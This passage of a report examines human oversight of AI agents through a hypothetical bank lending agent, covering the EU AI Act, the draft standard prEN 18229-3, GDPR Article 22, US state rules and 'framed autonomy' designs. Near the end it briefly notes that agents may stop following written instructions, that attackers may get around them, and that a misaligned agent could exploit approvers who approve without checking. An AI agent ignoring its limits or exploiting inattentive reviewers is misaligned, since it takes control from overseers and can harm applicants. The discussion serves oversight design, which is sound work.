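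According to Data Protection Report, an organisation that creates an agent for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs, becomes a provider. A bank that built its own agent to assess loan applications would probably become one too. It would then have the design duties in Article 14 as well as the staffing duties in Article 26, so it, rather than a supplier, would be responsible if the agent lacked a stop function.

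### The draft standard on human oversight

Neither article specifies how quickly an officer must be able to halt the agent, or how a supplier can show that the officer understands a score. Harmonised standards are supposed to specify this. According to the European Commission, a system that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to conform to the law, so an authority that believes otherwise has to prove it.

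The standard for oversight is prEN 18229-3, in which "prEN" marks a draft. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the British standards body, describes it as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It therefore concerns the bank's supplier more than the bank. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a contents list from the German standards body, shows how the drafters have organised the subject. (The draft itself is for sale, from €105.20.)

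In the drafters' approach, a provider first identifies risk scenarios, then considers how much time there is to react, and then selects and documents its measures. One scenario for the bank might be that the agent misreads a payslip and refuses the applicant. If the letter goes out ten minutes later, a weekly review would come too late to prevent the harm. In another scenario, the model slowly becomes less accurate for self-employed applicants. Nobody could see that in a single file, but a monthly review might be quick enough to catch it.

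The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories, which might work as follows at the bank:

- Retrospective review: an officer rereads a sample of last week's refusals.
- Alert-triggered intervention: the agent holds an application and calls an officer when the payslip and the bank statement disagree.
- Continuous monitoring: an officer follows the agent's decisions on a screen as it makes them.

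Reviewing past decisions fits Gaube and colleagues' wide definition of oversight better than the EDPS's narrow one. If the Commission accepts the draft, such reviews could count as human oversight under the Act.

A separate clause covers cases in which real-time intervention is technically infeasible. An AI system that balances an electricity grid may have to act in a fraction of a second, before anyone could judge whether to stop it. The law needs a clause like this, but providers could abuse it. For example, a provider could claim that human intervention is infeasible for the lending agent, even though the agent could wait an hour before sending a refusal and acts sooner only because the provider designed it that way.

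Other clauses address problems that a list of buttons would miss. One covers overload and conflict, which at the bank might mean 40 alerts at once, or two officers giving the agent opposite instructions. Another limits residual risk (the risk that remains after other measures) where the provider relies on the deployer for oversight. This could be one of the most useful parts of the standard, because the cheapest way for a provider to deal with a known weakness is to mention it in the instructions and leave the rest to the deployer.

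The draft also has separate requirements for four functions: disregard, override, reverse and transition to a safe state. An officer disregards a score when she decides without it, and overrides a decision when she replaces it with her own. She reverses a refusal by undoing it after it has taken effect, which may involve withdrawing a letter and reopening the application. Simply switching the system off might not leave it in a safe state, since an applicant could have received an approval but no loan. A safer design would freeze each application and show staff how far it had got.

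For remote biometric identification, clauses cover the independence of reviewers and technical measures to prevent unreviewed matches. Independence matters because a reviewer who can see that a colleague has already confirmed a match doesn't provide much of a second check.

DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies in charge of it, do not appear to have announced the outcome. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated on 21 October 2026, lists only the quality management standard, EN 18286, as published and the rest as still in development.

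The final version may be published quickly and with known faults. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures, agreed in October 2025, for the standards that support the Act. If the enquiry on a draft goes well, CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next edition. A loophole that a critic found in the clause on infeasibility might therefore remain in the first edition, although the Commission would still have to review the standard before citing it. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to make the standards process more open.

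AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a practical guide from Spain's AI agency, refers to prEN 18229-1, which then covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. The drafters have since given oversight its own part, so anyone using older guidance should check the number of the standard.

### What Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changed

The duties for credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. The duties for Annex III uses, including credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems in regulated products under Annex I apply from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed the duties mainly because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the national authorities.

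The regulation affects Articles 14 and 26 in several ways without changing their wording. The most important effect for the bank concerns older systems. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the duties start to apply, the duties cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. One sale before that date is enough to exempt later sales of the same model. The software company could therefore launch its scoring model in 2027 and sell it unchanged for years, and neither the company nor the bank would owe the oversight duties for it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but there is no final deadline for systems used by private lenders.

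This gap seriously weakens the argument for a legal duty on the grounds that it reaches every dangerous system. It might even discourage improvements, since a supplier that redesigned its model to treat self-employed applicants fairly could become subject to all the duties.

The regulation also softened the general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. A bank should not rely on this relaxed rule for its overseers, because Article 26 still requires them to be competent and trained.

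Another amendment matters if the bank builds its own agent from another company's software. The original supplier must normally give a new provider technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. The supplier doesn't have to do so if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system, so the bank should check the licence for this restriction before it starts building.

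The separate duty may become narrower for regulated products. The Commission can limit requirements, including those in Article 14, where existing product law protects people at least as well, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. The regulation also removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules.

The EU postponed the duty for credit scoring by 16 months before anyone had to comply with it, which weakens the argument that law is more dependable than a voluntary commitment. Still, the Parliament and the Council had to agree to the delay in public, after consulting data protection authorities, whereas a bank can drop a voluntary control at a single meeting.

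### Being able to intervene and doing it well

Even in full force, Article 14 would specify what overseers must be able to do but not how well they must do it. It sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and no maximum number of files they may review per hour. A loan officer might understand the model's limits, know about automation bias and have a working override button, yet not have pressed it in three years. The model may be very good, or she may have stopped reading the files. The supplier could satisfy every item in Article 14(4) in either case.

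McClune (2026) makes a broader version of this complaint in *AI's human in the loop means you*. She writes that nobody says exactly how companies should provide the overseer the Act requires, how anyone will enforce the requirement, or who the overseer is. The last point is a little unfair, since Article 26 sets four conditions and leaves the choice to the deployer, which knows its own staff. But she gives a useful warning by describing senior employees whom companies let go and then brought back as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. Such a contractor may be more competent than anyone left in the department but have no authority.

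The legal duty may also make people complacent. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, told Andrews in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about AI once somebody is overseeing it.

The draft standard partly addresses this, because it has a clause on testing for automation bias as well as one on awareness of it. A supplier could mix 100 wrong scores into a set of test applications and count how many the test users follow. Suppose they follow 70 with the first version of the screen, and 40 with a version that asks for their own judgment before it shows the score. The supplier would then know something about performance, and could choose the better screen before selling the system. Reaction timeframes help in the same way, since a tester can measure how long people take to notice a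 fault and halt the agent.

How much this adds depends on whether the final standard sets a pass mark. A supplier that must run the test but may accept any result has a fairly light duty. Following the standard is also optional, but a supplier that doesn't follow it loses the presumption of conformity and must show in some other way that people can effectively oversee its system.

The larger difficulty is that the supplier's test users are not the bank's loan officers. They may see 20 applications on a quiet morning, while an officer at the bank is on her sixtieth file of the day and has a target to meet. The draft standard is mainly for providers and has no counterpart for deployers, though the 2026 regulation added a requirement that the Commission issue guidelines on Article 26. A bank that wants to know how its own officers perform would have to run a similar test itself, with invented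 applications and the usual time per file.

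## Legal rights to human involvement in automated decisions

A rejected loan applicant's right to have a person review the decision comes from data protection law, chiefly Article 22 of the GDPR. That article applies to any fully automated decision with serious enough effects on someone, whether or not the system is high-risk. The applicant cannot use Article 14 or Article 26 of the AI Act to make a loan officer look at her file again.

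The AI Act's high-risk list leaves out systems that detect financial fraud, so the Act's human-oversight duties don't cover them. If a bank's fraud software freezes a customer's account and she can't pay her rent, Article 22 of the GDPR may still help her. Article 22 has applied since May 2018, while the AI Act's oversight duties for credit scoring start in December 2027.

### What Article 22 restricts

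Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Losing a state benefit is a legal effect. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is another example of a restricted decision, given in the regulation's preamble. A lending agent's request for a missing payslip would not have a significant enough effect to qualify.

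Although the text calls this a right, the EU Court of Justice reads it as a prohibition in principle, according to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows. A bank that automates its refusals without a lawful ground is therefore in breach even if no applicant objects.

The law firm TLT lists three such grounds as exceptions. The bank may automate the decision if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the applicant, if she gives explicit consent, or if EU or national law allows it. The EU's data protection authorities read "necessary" narrowly in joint guidelines finalised in February 2018, and they expect a company to show that less intrusive methods would not work. A bank with 400 applications a day and enough officers to read them would find that hard to show, though an online lender with 40,000 might manage it.

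A bank that relies on contract or consent must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Under the 2018 guidelines, the person who intervenes needs the authority and ability to change the outcome, and should reassess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds. A self-employed applicant could send tax returns that the model was not given. If the bank relies on a national law instead, that law must provide suitable safeguards. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

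The right to human intervention in Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions. If a loan officer properly weighs the file and then refuses the loan, the applicant has no right under Article 22 to have the decision reviewed, even if the officer was wrong.

### SCHUFA, Uber and Ola

In its December 2023 ruling in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice considered what counts as a decision. A bank had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. She wanted to know how the agency had calculated it. According to TLT, SCHUFA argued that it had made no automated decision, because the bank was responsible for accepting or rejecting her.

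The court disagreed, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when it decides. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, traces this to two arguments. The first was the German court's finding that a poor SCHUFA score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The second was that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted. The law firm Matheson explains that, in that case, OQ could not demand the reasoning from the agency, and the bank could not supply it because it generally wouldn't have it. According to Michalsons, another law firm, the Court of Justice then sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to determine whether German law provided an exception.

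The ruling matters most to companies that score people for many lenders, as SCHUFA does. Such a company could legally count as the decision-maker even if it has no contact with applicants and employs no loan officers. But if a supplier only runs a model on a bank's instructions, the GDPR makes the bank responsible for that processing.

The reasoning still poses a legal risk for the bank itself. If its officers nearly always follow the score, a court could question whether they are really making the decisions, although the Court of Justice set no percentage for "strongly".

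The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with token human involvement more directly in April 2023, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. Uber said specialist staff had investigated first, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed and described the staff's role as little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had, and nobody had heard the drivers' side before deactivating their accounts. In the Ola case, the court also applied Article 22 to fraud probability scores and to the earnings profiles Ola used to allocate rides.

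These are national rulings, so courts in other member states need not follow them. But they show that a bank might have to prove what the officer knew, what she read and whether she could have contacted the applicant.

### The Digital Omnibus and Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposal would have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made it. This would have removed the main obstacle for the bank with 400 applications a day. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

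The package has not changed Article 22 so far. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains that lawmakers separated the AI Act proposals from the rest. The regulation that postponed the Act's duties in July 2026 did not amend Article 22. A Council of the EU note for a meeting on 24 April 2026 shows that member states were still negotiating the GDPR changes. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft of the member states' first compromise text no longer contained the change to Article 22.

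### A rejected loan under both laws

Suppose the lending agent refuses a self-employed applicant. The bank has assigned a loan officer to oversee the agent. She has the training and authority that Article 26 of the AI Act requires, monitors its decisions on a screen and can halt the agent. For many loans, this arrangement could satisfy the Act.

But the officer saw this refusal as one line among a hundred and never opened the file. The refusal was therefore solely automated, so the bank needs one of the three exceptions. If it relies on contract or consent, the applicant must also be able to reach somebody who will hear her arguments. The officer could reverse the refusal, but her job doesn't require her to read the applicant's tax returns or reply to the applicant's letter. Having the officer approve every refusal might not solve this either. If she has 90 seconds per file and nearly always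 agrees with the agent, a court might call her role symbolic, as in the Uber case.

Now suppose the bank has the officer hear appeals instead of working at the screen. She spends an hour on each case, reads whatever the applicant sends and can grant the loan. This is close to what Article 22 requires. But suppose the agent refuses 100 applicants a day, ten of them wrongly, and only one in every 20 wrongly refused applicants files an appeal. The officer then sees one wrongful refusal every two days, and the other 19 from those two days stand. She also never sees loans that the agent should not have approved, because applicants don't appeal approvals.

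This arrangement would probably fall short of the AI Act, because an appeals officer sees decisions only after they have taken effect and may have no power to stop the agent. The bank would need both roles once the AI Act's duties apply. It could give them to one team if the team had time for both. Combining the roles would help the team find faults in the model, because a run of successful appeals from self-employed applicants, for example, is good evidence of one.

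### Tests of human involvement in the UK and the United States

Other jurisdictions have written their own tests of when a person's involvement is real:

| Rule | Who must comply | What the person must know and be able to do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Organisations that take significant decisions about people using their personal data | Have a "meaningful" part in taking the decision, which the law does not define further | 5 February 2026 |
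| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | Businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or data | Know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Anyone doing business in the state who uses a covered tool, with exemptions for some sectors | Understand the output's purpose, limits and main factors, consider the primary evidence, avoid defaulting to the output, and have training and authority to override | 1 January 2027 |
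| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Have enough training to use the system and manage its risks, and be able to intervene | April 2025, with a year to put the practices in place |

The tests for human involvement have different functions. In the UK and California, a decision with enough human involvement falls outside the rules on automated decisions. Colorado's definition describes the person who reconsiders a decision after someone complains.

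**The UK** kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a British bank may generally let software refuse loans if it tells applicants about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter limits remain mainly for sensitive data.

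Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision came from profiling, and ministers may specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker, because their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A spy agency would therefore only need an official who could have stepped in, even if they never did, while a bank would have to show that its officer was meaningfully involved in the decision.

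The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, is updating its guidance, which is supposed to supply the remaining detail. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) contains a draft from 31 March. According to an article from the legal directory Chambers and Partners, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have authority to change the outcome. On that reading, the appeals officer's involvement would not make the original refusal any less automated. The law firm Edwin Coe expected final guidance later in 2026, with a statutory code to follow.

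**California's** rules have a higher threshold. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output without human involvement. The three-part test in the table defines that involvement. A loan officer who understands the score and reads the file but needs a manager's permission to depart from the score would fail the third part, so the bank could not count her review as human involvement.

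Businesses must comply with California's rules only if they have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. The state's privacy law also exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. The rules cover lending, but much of the information banks collect from loan applicants is exempt, so the rules may matter more to employers and landlords than to banks.

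A covered business must normally let people opt out of the automated decision. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the business can instead offer an appeal to a human reviewer. For most companies the appeal is probably cheaper, because only people who are unhappy with the result will use it.

**Colorado** has moved from rules that resembled a governance programme to rights for the people affected by automated decisions. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, never took effect, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law dropped the earlier requirements for risk management and impact assessments and instead provides for notices, explanations and a right to human review.

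Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when an automated output "materially influences" an important decision, such as one on a loan, meaning that the output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome. A person who receives an adverse outcome may ask for meaningful human review. Adverse outcomes include much worse terms as well as refusals, so an applicant might qualify for review if the bank charged her 19% interest and similar applicants 9%. California's rules cover only decisions to provide or deny a service.

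The bank has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Draft rules from August 2026 would have weighed the size and reversibility of the harm against the company's size and the supply of qualified reviewers, according to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog. Under those rules, a family refused a mortgage would have had a stronger claim to a review than someone refused credit for a sofa.

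The state's attorney general adopted a later version of the rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that a company must confirm a request for review within 10 days and complete the review within 45, without help from AI. The bank's agent therefore could not summarise the file for the reviewer. The rules were not yet final in early December. A court order has also paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules in a challenge by the AI company xAI. EPIC, a privacy group, criticises the law for exempting many industries and not letting individuals sue.

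US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to credit. It would not bind a private bank, but it might cover an agency that used a model to decide on disaster loans. The minimum practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, training for operators, human oversight and, where appropriate, timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum therefore combines human oversight of the system, as in the AI Act, with human review of decisions, as in Article 22 of the GDPR. It is easier to relax than either law, since an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing and a later administration can replace the memorandum.

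### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

A rule that applies only to fully automated decisions gives companies a reason to add a person who does very little. If a bank refuses 100 applicants a day, an officer who spends 30 seconds on each refusal needs 50 minutes, while a proper review of 15 minutes each would take 25 hours. If the 30-second check were enough to take every refusal outside Article 22 of the GDPR, the bank would no longer need one of the article's exceptions, and the applicants would lose their rights under it to be heard and to contest the decision.

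European regulators' 2018 guidelines say that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that oversight has to be more than a token gesture. Colorado's older privacy rules go further. As Davis Wright Tremaine explains, they divide automated processing into "solely automated", "human reviewed" and "human involved". A company must let people opt out of profiling in the first two cases. It may refuse in the third, but only if a person gives the data or output meaningful consideration and has authority over the result, so a glance at each output is not enough.

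The weakness of this approach is that outsiders rarely see the review. An applicant who receives a refusal letter with an officer's name on it can't tell whether the officer spent 30 seconds or 15 minutes on the case. ICO (2026), an impact assessment for the UK's draft guidance, cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

Staney reports that under Colorado's new rules, the state presumes an AI score influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw it before or while deciding. The company can rebut this presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. In one example from the rules, a hiring manager interviews candidates and reads their work but also sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies, but the company can probably rebut it with evidence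 of the manager's review.

Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected to the October draft in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Under that draft, the presumption arose when a reviewer had seen the output and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw argued that this confused correlation with causation, since the presumption would apply to a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion independently. He added that it would weaken the incentive to have people review decisions at all.

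He is right that agreement proves little. The adopted wording, as Staney quotes it, no longer depends on agreement, which widens the presumption to also cover reviewers who disagreed with the tool. The argument about incentives is less convincing, because the presumption only requires the company to give the applicant a notice, an explanation and, on request, a review. It doesn't make the decision unlawful, and a company with careful reviewers can avoid even these duties by keeping records of the reviewers' work.

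Another answer is to make it easier for organisations to admit that their decisions are automated. A British bank that admits its refusals are automatic now has to provide four safeguards but usually doesn't need a special legal ground, so it has less reason to hire someone to approve them as a formality. The federal memorandum removes more of that incentive, because a system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. Under the British approach, however, more applicants will probably receive a decision that nobody has considered, and those who don't know their rights or lack the time to appeal will be left with it.

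Colorado's approach could be gamed too. Decisions that depart from the tool's output count as evidence of independent review, so a bank could tell its officers to overrule the score in a few harmless cases each month. An investigator might detect this by checking whether the overrides cluster among small loans or applications just below the cut-off, and whether the officers recorded their reasons.

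## The case for process-centred autonomy: limits and approvals for each step of the work

Most legal tests of human involvement concern whether a person took part in a decision, such as the refusal of a loan. By that point the lending agent has already searched for the applicant's documents, written to her about a missing payslip, compared the payslip with her bank statements and obtained the score. If it left a tax return out of the file at the start, an officer who spends 15 minutes on the refusal may still get it wrong.

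A process-centred approach therefore sets the agent's authority separately for each step. The main argument for it is that one process mixes harmless actions with serious ones, so a single rule for the whole agent suits most of them badly. Suppose the agent takes 12 actions per application and the bank receives 400 applications a day. If officers must approve every action, they face 4,800 requests a day, which take 40 hours at 30 seconds each. Most of that time goes on actions like opening a payslip. In the same 40 hours, officers could spend 15 minutes reviewing each of the day's 100 refusals and have 15 hours left for other serious cases.

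The AI Act gives credit scoring a single high-risk label, which doesn't show which of the 12 actions need a person. But Article 14's requirement of proportionate oversight allows this to be decided for each step.

### Levels of automation for each part of a task

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is the classic statement of this idea. It divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. In air traffic control, for example, a computer might collect radar data and predict conflicts on its own but leave the controller to choose which aircraft should turn.

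The degrees come from an older scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' own agents by risk, traces it to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised ten levels of automation for operating undersea equipment remotely. At the lowest level the person does everything, and at the highest the computer decides and acts alone. In between, the computer might suggest one option, carry it out if the person approves, or carry it out unless the person vetoes it in time.

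The bank could set the lending agent's authority like this:

| Function | The agent's work | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collects payslips and bank statements | Acts alone, using approved sources |
| Analysing it | Compares the documents and obtains the score | Acts alone, but reports any mismatch |
| Deciding | Proposes to approve or refuse the loan | Decides small approvals; an officer decides the rest |
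| Acting | Sends the letter and releases the money | Acts alone once someone with authority has decided |

Parasuraman and his colleagues suggest that designers choose a level of automation by first considering how it would affect the user's workload, awareness of what is going on, complacency and skills. An officer who never collects documents herself, for instance, may get worse at noticing that one is missing. They would then have designers consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a bad outcome would cause.

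Small choices within each of the four functions can change the result, so the functions are not a ranking from harmless to serious. For example, an agent that leaves out a tax return while "gathering information" may have settled the outcome before anyone decides anything. The bank therefore has to divide the work more finely and look for these choices within each function.

The bank also has to choose who controls the order of the steps. Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026), in *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*, separate the people or programs that carry out each activity from the orchestrator, which guides the process from start to finish. Either can be a human, a rule-based system or an agent. The bank could let the agent read documents and draft letters while a rule-based program moves each application from one step to the next. The agent then couldn't skip the officer's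 review, because it wouldn't control what happens after the draft. However, a rule-based program may halt on a case that nobody foresaw.

### Framed autonomy

*Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani et al., 2026) proposes a looser arrangement called framed autonomy, in which the agent chooses its own actions within a frame. The paper is a manifesto by 18 researchers, some of them at IBM, SAP and Meta, and grew out of a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It extends business process management, the discipline of coordinating an organisation's activities to achieve a goal.

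The manifesto distinguishes normative frames, which specify what an agent must, may and must not do, from operational frames, which specify how to do the work. For example, a normative frame might require a university's agent to reject any assignment that a student submits after the deadline. An operational frame could add that the agent must look up the student's name and ID, record them in a database and email the student. Calvanese and colleagues suggest replacing these three instructions with a single prohibition on deleting a rejected assignment without informing the student. The agent could then decide whether to send the email or update the database first.

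An organisation must also decide what a frame applies to. If the bank uses one agent for all of its lending, it can place a frame on the process and hold that agent to it. If it uses separate agents to collect documents, assess applications and send letters, it can frame each agent, a group of them or the whole process. Separate frames limit the damage if an attacker takes over one agent, because each agent can access only what its own work requires.

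But the process as a whole might go wrong even if every agent obeys its own frame. For example, the collecting agent might fail to find a tax return, and the assessing agent might then correctly apply the rules to the file it receives and refuse the applicant based on half her income. A rule for the whole process, such as "no refusal on an incomplete file", would prevent this if the bank made someone responsible for applying it. Money limits raise the same problem. If three agents may each lend €5,000 to the same customer, she could borrow €15,000 unless something adds up the loans.

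### A short frame for the lending agent

A frame for the bank's agent might contain these rules:

| Part of the work | Rule | How the bank could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting documents | The agent may use any source on the approved list and may write to the applicant twice | Access rights and a limit in the email system |
| Building the file | It must keep every document it receives and list any that are missing | A separate program compares the file with the record of incoming documents |
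| Scoring | It must use the current model and may not alter the score | The model writes the score to the file, which the agent can only read |
| Small approvals | It may approve a loan of up to €5,000 if the file is complete and the score is above the cut-off | The payment system checks all three conditions |
| Refusals and larger loans | It may draft a letter but may not send it until an officer has decided; if no officer is available, the application waits | The email system requires the officer's release |
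| Disputes | It must stop and call an officer if documents disagree or the applicant disputes a fact | Partly a program, partly the agent's own judgment |
| Total lending | All agents together may approve no more than €200,000 a day | A single counter in the payment system |
| Changes | It may not change its own instructions, access or limits | The agent has no access to them |

Within these rules, the agent can work in whatever order suits the case. It might ask for every document at the start, or obtain the score first and then follow up on a missing payslip. The rules also define the loan officer's job, which a general instruction to "oversee the agent" would not do.

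### Writing frames and enforcing them

The late-assignment example shows how easily a frame can go wrong. The single prohibition doesn't require the agent to record anything in the database. An agent that rejected an assignment and never deleted it could also obey the prohibition without telling the student. A more careful author would add an obligation to inform the student within, for example, a day. A real lending frame might have dozens of rules and many more such gaps, and the people who know lending best may have little practice looking for them.

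Calvanese and colleagues list how to write frames among the open problems. They suggest that language models could draft rules from ordinary text, and that software could infer rules from the records of well-behaved agents. Inferring rules from records would need particular care at a bank. If officers have followed the score in 99 out of 100 applications, the software might infer that following the score is a rule.

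Another open problem is enforcing the rules while the agent is working. The manifesto points to formal logic that permits an agent to take only legal actions. This suits rules about things the bank's systems record, such as the size of a loan. It is much less suited to the rule on disputes, because something has to read the applicant's email and judge whether she is disputing a fact. Even the rule on refusals is only partly enforceable, since the email system can confirm that an officer clicked "release" but not that she read the file.

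IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, recommends fixed technical limits wherever possible. An access control that blocks a tool is more reliable than a written instruction not to use it, which an agent may stop following or an attacker may get around. Where a limit is less reliable, the guidance advises extra monitoring or human review. This gives the bank a reason to sort its rules by how it can enforce them and to have its officers review the work where technical limits are weakest.

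The manifesto also raises the possibility of rewarding agents for staying within their frames. It describes compliance as a matter of degree, with agents expected to learn which parts of a frame they could give less priority without breaching safety or policy. This is a poor basis for the ban on unreviewed refusals, which the bank needs the agent to obey every time, though it might be fine for a preference about the tone of letters.

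If an agent stays within its frame and still harms someone, the manifesto leaves open whether the fault lies with the developer, the model's provider or the organisation that set the frame. At the bank, a bad loan within the €5,000 limit looks like the responsibility of whoever chose the limit, so the frame should record that person's name.

### What process managers expect from agents

People who manage business processes seem to like this approach, though the evidence is limited. Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Business Process Management*, interviewed 22 of them for 60 to 90 minutes each. The participants wanted configurable autonomy, with agents handling low-risk tasks such as preparing data and people keeping control of riskier ones such as system changes and messages to outsiders. Some suggested starting with simple tasks and widening an agent's authority as trust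 grew. One said that an agent needs the same framework as the employee it replaces, including what to do when it runs into difficulties.

None of the 22 participants had practical experience with agentic AI, and only ten knew the term. They often based their expectations on older software robots that follow fixed scripts. The interviews therefore show what managers wanted before they had tried agents, not whether configurable autonomy works. Most participants came from selected multinational companies, so a small lender might have different views. Two of the study's five authors also co-wrote the manifesto, so the interviews are only weak independent support for it.

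### Five roles for an agent's user

Configurable autonomy needs names for its settings. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that remains for the agent's user:

| Level | User's role | What a loan officer might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: directs the work and asks the agent for help | Assess an application and have the agent summarise a bank statement |
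| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over | Read the tax returns while the agent checks the payslips |
| 3 | Consultant: gives advice and preferences to an agent that leads | Advise the agent on how to treat irregular income |
| 4 | Approver: removes obstacles and signs off consequential actions | Release or block a letter that the agent has drafted |
| 5 | Observer: can monitor the agent and switch it off, but not redirect it | Read the activity log |

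The main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Designers can require a very capable agent to ask before each action and let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. So the bank has no automatic reason to remove the officer when the software company releases a better model.

Feng and colleagues assign one level to a whole agent, but the roles are more useful when the bank applies them to individual steps. The officer could be an observer while the agent collects documents and take a more active role when it proposes a refusal. An approver might be too passive for refusals, because she would only be confirming a choice the agent has already made. A collaborator who forms her own view of the file before she sees the draft would be a better safeguard.

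Their paper also lists unsolved problems with the approver's role. Users may approve requests without thinking, which a misaligned agent could exploit, and an agent may fail to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. A frame that sends every refusal to an officer helps with the last problem, because the agent doesn't have to judge which refusals are important. It doesn't prevent the officer from approving without thinking.

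These terms could mislead a bank that borrows them, because the paper defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI agent. An agent with an "approver" may therefore have no human approver. If a loan applicant makes the request, the user is the applicant, not the loan officer.

Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies issue autonomy certificates, which would set the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular setting. Adding a tool could invalidate the certificate. To find the level, a tester would have the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then give it increasing help until it succeeded. An agent that succeeded alone would count as level 5. The test partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues want to keep separate from autonomy, and it wouldn't by itself show that the lending agent stops at a refusal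 when its frame requires it to.

### Singapore's guidance and how companies apply it

Singapore has turned similar ideas into practical advice. It launched a framework for agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026, as its digital ministry announced in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA issued a revised version in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

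The framework distinguishes an agent's action-space, meaning what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, meaning how far it decides for itself. The bank can shrink the agent's action-space by removing access to the payment system, or reduce its autonomy by giving it a fixed procedure. The framework's risk factors include whether an agent can change data or only read it, how complex its task is, and whether anyone can reverse what it does.

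IMDA recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent, and for any others that users want to approve. It also recommends recording how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. Few overrides and very short response times may mean that reviewers are approving actions without checking them.

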